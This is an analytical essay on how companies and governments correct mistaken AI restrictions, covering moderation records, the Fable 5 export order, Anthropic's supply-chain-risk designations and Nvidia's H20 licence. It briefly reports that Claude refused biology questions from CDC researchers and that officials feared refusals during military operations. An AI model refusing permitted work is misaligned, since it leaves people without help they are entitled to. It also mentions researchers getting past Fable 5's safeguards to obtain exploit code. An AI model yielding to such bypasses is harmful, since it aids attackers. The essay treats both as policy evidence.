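To correct a chat model after training, engineers have to train it further on examples that follow the corrected rule, because the model has no list of labels they can edit. This further training can go too far. A model that has learned to answer one kind of medical question more freely may also start answering questions it should refuse. Retraining from an earlier version is cleaner but usually costs far more.

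To check whether the old rule still has an effect, the company can write questions that the rule wrongly blocked and pair each with a similar question that it never covered. It should test the classifier and the chat model separately on both sets. If either one still blocks the first set much more often, the old rule still affects it. The company should repeat the test on each new model, because the mistake may have passed into the new model's training data. Anthropic should also keep the Fable 5 answers it deliberately weakened out of its training data, or a later model may learn from them.

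### What to record and how long to keep it

A company can reopen old decisions only if it can find the affected ones and see what happened in each. These records would let it do so:

| Record | What it lets a reviewer do | Includes the user's messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the rule and of any internal guidance | Find decisions made while the mistake was in force | No |
| Reason code for the exact rule and any exception considered | Separate affected decisions from others under the same policy | No |
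| Version, score and threshold of the classifier, or the moderator's answers | Find out whether a person or a program made the error | No |
| Whether the decision became training data | Correct the label | No |
| What the company told the user, and when | Find people who had no real chance to appeal | No |
| The message or post that led to the decision | Decide the case again under the corrected rule | Yes |

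Facebook's difficulties show why the reason code has to be precise. The company knew it had removed a post under its policy on dangerous organisations, but that policy covers posts as different as praise for a massacre and discussion of a prisoner's treatment. A code for "call to action in support of a designated person" would have given reviewers a much smaller set to search. Facebook also handled reports from governments the same way as reports from users, so it could not say how many removals had followed a government's request. More than four years after the Board recommended publishing that number, Meta was still tracking its work on the recommendation.

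Anthropic has made a useful start with Fable 5, whose refusals to software developers now carry a category, such as biology or AI development, that developers can store. If Anthropic later finds that refusals in one category rested on a mistake, developers can search their own records for affected requests without waiting for the company to contact them.

The strongest objection to keeping more records is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and hackers can steal stored conversations. Governments can also demand them. OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026. EU data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The possibility of discovering a mistake later is a weak reason to keep everyone's conversations indefinitely.

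Only the last row of the table contains what the user wrote. The other records are still personal data if they identify an account, though they reveal much less. A company also has to keep some information about a banned user to stop that person from opening another account. If it keeps someone's phone number to enforce a ban, privacy is a weak argument for deleting the reason for the ban. It should keep these five records for as long as the ban lasts.

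Companies should keep users' messages for less time than other records. A policy Anthropic published in 2025 allowed it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and its classifiers' safety scores for up to seven. A reviewer in the fifth year could therefore see that a classifier had flagged a conversation as dangerous, but could not check whether the flag was correct. Keeping all the conversations for seven years would fix this but greatly reduce privacy, mostly for people whose cases nobody will ever reopen.

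A better compromise is to keep the message behind each ban until the time for appeals has passed, and then keep only a random sample. With 1,000 cases for each major rule, a company could estimate the rule's error rate to within about 3 percentage points. The company should encrypt the sample and let only staff who review past decisions open it. It should also let banned users download the messages that led to the ban, unless these contain something dangerous or illegal, so that they can keep evidence for a later challenge.

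Under this arrangement, a company can learn that a rule was wrong but cannot re-examine most of the cases decided under it. If the sample shows that most bans under the rule were mistaken, the company should restore every account whose messages it has deleted, except where other records point to a serious danger. If only a few were mistaken, it should offer each user whose messages it has deleted a new account under the corrected rule, and monitor that account more closely for a while. A company that finds this too risky for a particular rule, such as one on biological weapons, has a good reason to keep messages longer for that rule only.

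## Government restrictions on AI models and developers

Governments often restrict AI companies faster, and with less explanation, than those companies restrict their users. Since 2025 the US government has restricted an AI model, an AI developer and a type of AI chip. It later lifted two of the restrictions and is still defending the third in court. Officials do not seem to have conceded that any of the three was a mistake, so outsiders have to work out what went wrong and what the government owes those it affected.

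### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The order against Claude Fable 5 came and went within three weeks:

- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. It gives Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switches both off for everyone.
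- **26 June:** The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** It lifts the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns.

The government worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

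In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, but if it is right, the examples in the report gave attackers almost nothing new.

That still wouldn't show that officials were wrong to worry on 12 June. A method that gets a model to exploit a routine flaw might also get it to do something much worse, and nobody could rule that out from the routine flaw alone. Anthropic says the method unlocked only harmless tasks that its safeguards block as a precaution, but it said this after two weeks of testing.

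Little independent evidence is public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation when he withdrew the controls, but his department does not seem to have published it. Anthropic says the department's AI standards centre, CAISI, tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That would be awkward for the department, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Amazon helped review the report but does not seem to have said publicly how serious it thought the report was.

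The government's decision to lift the order doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic had by then added a classifier that blocks the reported method. The government may have lifted the order because the danger was never real, because the classifier removed it, or because Anthropic had agreed to closer cooperation. CAISI could tell the first two explanations apart by giving Amazon's prompts to the original Fable 5, the new version and several weaker models, and it could publish the results without the prompts.

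Customers and Anthropic bore the losses, and the government does not seem to have compensated anyone. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic included it in most paid plans for a week, up to half of a user's weekly limit, and then charged extra for it. Anthropic thanked users for their patience but announced no refunds. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it warned that similar orders could follow and could damage its reputation whatever their outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

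Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to how the government did so. It asked for a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. It also argued that no model can yet resist every attempt to get round its safeguards, so a government that acted on every narrow bypass would stop all new releases. This is a good argument against treating every bypass as an emergency, but a weaker one against a short suspension while someone finds out how much the bypass exposes.

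### Two designations and two courts

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no defence contractor could do business with it.

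Officials wrote a four-page memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk two business days later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the memo contained the government's entire rationale. Nothing in the department's files from before that week identified Anthropic as such a risk, although officials had spent 18 months vetting it for a Top Secret clearance.

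The department used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: court blocks the designation and the wider federal ban | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: government acted unlawfully | 25 September: designation upheld, two votes to one |
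| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

In April the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). This comparison left out the company's customers and anyone else who might hesitate to criticise the government. Leaving the supply-chain risk designation in place also meant that, if it was mistaken, the harm would continue for months before a court decided.

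The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government asked to keep its designation in place while it reconsidered. Judge Rita Lin refused because the errors were serious and the government had shown no harm from five months without the designation. The second reason is less persuasive than it looks because the other designation was in force throughout, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own contracts. Those five months show that the wider ban was unnecessary, but they are much weaker evidence about Claude in military systems.

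Lin left the details of the remedy to a separate order. Lawyers later described a permanent injunction, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in that case. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

A week after the August ruling, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This was true of the second designation, which the California court had no power over. But he did not explain that a court had struck down the first, or describe the scope of the second. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds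 Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A contractor who knew only about Michael's post might have dropped Claude unnecessarily.

The Washington court upheld the second designation three weeks later. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to work in the middle of an operation, whatever Anthropic's motives. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

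The California court had given much less weight to what seems to be the same refusal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which blocks some biology questions, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with the result. The episode is decent evidence that a general-purpose model can be unsuitable for specialised work, but it does little to show that the company is a threat.

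Thayer (2026) makes a better argument for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objecting that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware. Both are good reasons for the military to buy from another supplier, but they don't explain why a company that makes office software for the military should have to stop using Claude in unrelated work.

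On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

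### What it would take to undo the designation

Customers who leave because of a designation may not return after it is struck down. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying. The company estimated that, unless the court blocked the measures, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. No court has awarded it damages.

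It isn't clear how many government contracts Anthropic has lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years.

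If the second designation also falls, undoing both would involve several separate jobs:

1. The department would have to withdraw its instructions to contractors, and tell everyone it had asked for a promise not to use Claude that the promise no longer applied.
2. Agencies would have to restore Anthropic's security approvals if they had withdrawn any, instead of making it repeat a vetting process that took 18 months.
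3. Agencies that had replaced Claude only because of the ban would have to let Anthropic compete when those contracts next came up.
4. Someone would have to decide who pays for the business that Anthropic lost in the meantime.

The third job is slow because cancelling the replacement suppliers' contracts would move the loss from one innocent company to another. These suppliers have hired staff and built systems for the work they won after the ban. Waiting for their contracts to end is fairer, provided that the agency doesn't renew them automatically.

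Recovering money is even harder. The main statute for challenging US agencies lets courts set aside agency decisions but not award damages. Anthropic could bring a separate claim over a cancelled federal contract, but most such contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience and pay for work already done, not for lost profits. The partner that switched models has no government contract that covers Anthropic's loss.

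Anthropic also shouldn't recover everything it lost. The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude because it disliked the terms, so Anthropic would have lost some of this business anyway. Its strongest claims concern customers who had no part in the dispute, such as the partner working for the food and drug regulator. No one has suggested that the regulator's work involved autonomous weapons. The government should repair the harm the designation caused beyond that of an ordinary decision to change supplier.

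Anthropic's success since then makes these losses easy to overlook. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that lost its defence customers for half a year might have gone out of business before it could win in court.

### Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip to stay within the limits on exports to China that the Biden administration set in 2023. On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told the company that it would now need a licence to sell the chip there, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Its stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The concern had some basis, because although the H20 calculates much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, it moves data in and out of memory very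 quickly, which makes it good at running AI models that have already been trained.

In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all. Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare earth magnets. A group of security experts and former officials urged him to restore the restriction because the H20 would help China run advanced AI, including for its military.

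None of the July reasons contradicts the one from April. A chip can be Nvidia's fourth-best and still be useful in a supercomputer. The government seems to have decided it cared more about trade and market share, rather than discovering that the danger was imaginary. If so, the April decision wasn't mistaken in the way the 5-micron line was, and Nvidia's complaint is about being caught by a change of policy. The complaint is still serious, because the company had built the chip to follow the government's own rule.

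Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion that spring for chips and supplies it could no longer use. It also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. AMD, a smaller rival whose China chip also needed a licence, took a charge of about $800 million.

The reversal undid very little of this. In August the two companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China, so they had to pay to regain a market they had lost through no fault of their own. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold none to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July. It sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4%, of its charge. In December the government also agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for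 a 25% share.

### How the corrections compare

| | Fable 5 order | Anthropic designation | H20 licence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed it | The Commerce Department, after talks with Anthropic | A court in California; a court in Washington left the second designation standing | The administration, after lobbying by Nvidia and trade talks with China |
| Time until relief | 14 days for some US users of Mythos 5, 18 days to full lifting | 27 days to a temporary block, 6 months to a final ruling | About 3 months |
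| What came back | Access to the models | Freedom for civilian agencies to use Claude, and for contractors outside the second designation | Permission to sell, with a 15% charge |
| What did not | Lost working time and revenue | Use by the Pentagon, and customers who had switched | Lost sales, most of the $4.5 billion charge, and much of Chinese demand |
| Public finding about the original reason | None | Yes, but the two courts disagree | None |

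The department that issued an order could lift it much faster than a court could reach a final judgment. But in both cases where officials reversed themselves, the company gave something in return. Anthropic promised earlier access to its models, staff to work with government testers and computing power for joint research. Nvidia gave up part of its revenue. Some of Anthropic's promises may be good for safety, but a company that needs its product back can hardly refuse, and once it has a deal, it has little reason to ask for a public finding.

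The court gave Anthropic relief without asking for anything in return, and published 59 pages on what the evidence showed. But it was slower, and it could correct only the designation before it. That limit is bad for customers, who need to know whether they can use a product, whichever statute forbids it. When a government bases two restrictions on the same evidence and a court finds that evidence false, the government should review both.

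Export controls are especially hard to correct from outside the government. Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from ordinary judicial review, so a company usually can't invoke the *Chenery* rule to hold officials to the reasons they gave. Constitutional claims remain possible, but they don't cover an honest mistake about what a model can do. Correcting such a mistake therefore depends on someone in the government choosing to review the decision.

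### Review dates for emergency orders

An emergency order should expire on a set date unless officials renew it, and it should include a record of the evidence they had when they issued it. US federal courts already follow a similar practice with temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but must explain in writing why the order could not wait. It expires after at most 14 days, and the judge can ordinarily extend it only once, for the same period.

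The date is there because evidence arrives quickly once the affected party is allowed to respond. On 17 March, Michael told the California court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. In his next statement, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and wrote about the risk of future updates instead. If the government had asked Anthropic first, it could have learned this before the designation rather than three weeks after.

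The record matters because the government's reasons can change. It first feared a shutdown, then feared what Anthropic might put in a new version, and nobody could have shown this change without the March documents. For a model like Fable 5, a useful record would include what the bypass let people do, which weaker models officials had tried it on, and what result would persuade them to lift the order. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for scoring such bypasses. It rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily people can find the method. Officials could use a scale like this, but companies that sell models shouldn't be the only ones to set it.

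The main objection to waiting for a complete record before acting is that people can die in the meantime if the threat is real. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to handle the suspected fault and let the planes keep flying. The agency itself estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It grounded the plane only after another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

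This is a strong argument against demanding proof before an order, but a review date comes afterwards. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a bypass exposes a serious danger, which would do $50 million of harm a day. Switching the model off costs $4 million a day. The expected harm of leaving it on is:

0.20 × 50 = $10 million a day

Officials should switch the model off immediately, because waiting five days for better evidence would cost an expected 5 × (10 − 4) = $30 million. Suppose that after five days, tests on weaker models lower the estimated chance of serious danger to 4%. The expected harm of leaving the model on falls to $2 million a day, so each further day of suspension wastes $2 million. If the order lasts 18 days because nobody has to review it, the last 13 waste $26 million. With a review on day 7, the waste is only $4 million.

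If an order has an expiry date, officials may lift it because the date has come rather than because the danger has passed, particularly if the tests are difficult. Whether an order lapses or continues by default should depend on what happens if officials lift it by mistake. The government can have a hosted model like Fable 5 switched off again within hours, so an order against it should lapse unless someone renews it. Nobody can recall a chip that has reached a Chinese data centre or a model that people have downloaded. Restrictions on exporting chips or releasing downloadable models should therefore continue until officials lift them, but officials should still have to publish a review by a fixed date.

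Renewal can also become routine. Under a 1976 statute, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. To avoid this, each renewal of an order against an AI model should require new evidence and approval from someone who did not issue the order. For a hosted model, 14 days seems a reasonable first limit. That limit would have brought the Fable 5 order up for review on 26 June, the day the government began to let some organisations use the model again.

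Some evidence has to stay secret, since publishing a working bypass would help attackers. Officials can publish a summary and give the full record to an independent reviewer with the right clearance and to the company, which needs the details to fix the fault.

These rules would achieve little if officials could avoid them by asking informally. In June, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave it to a small group of partners whose details it shared with the authorities, TechRadar reports, citing Reuters. A company that depends on government goodwill will find such a request hard to refuse, and it has no order to challenge. Officials should therefore put these requests in writing, with a reason and an end date, as they would for an order.
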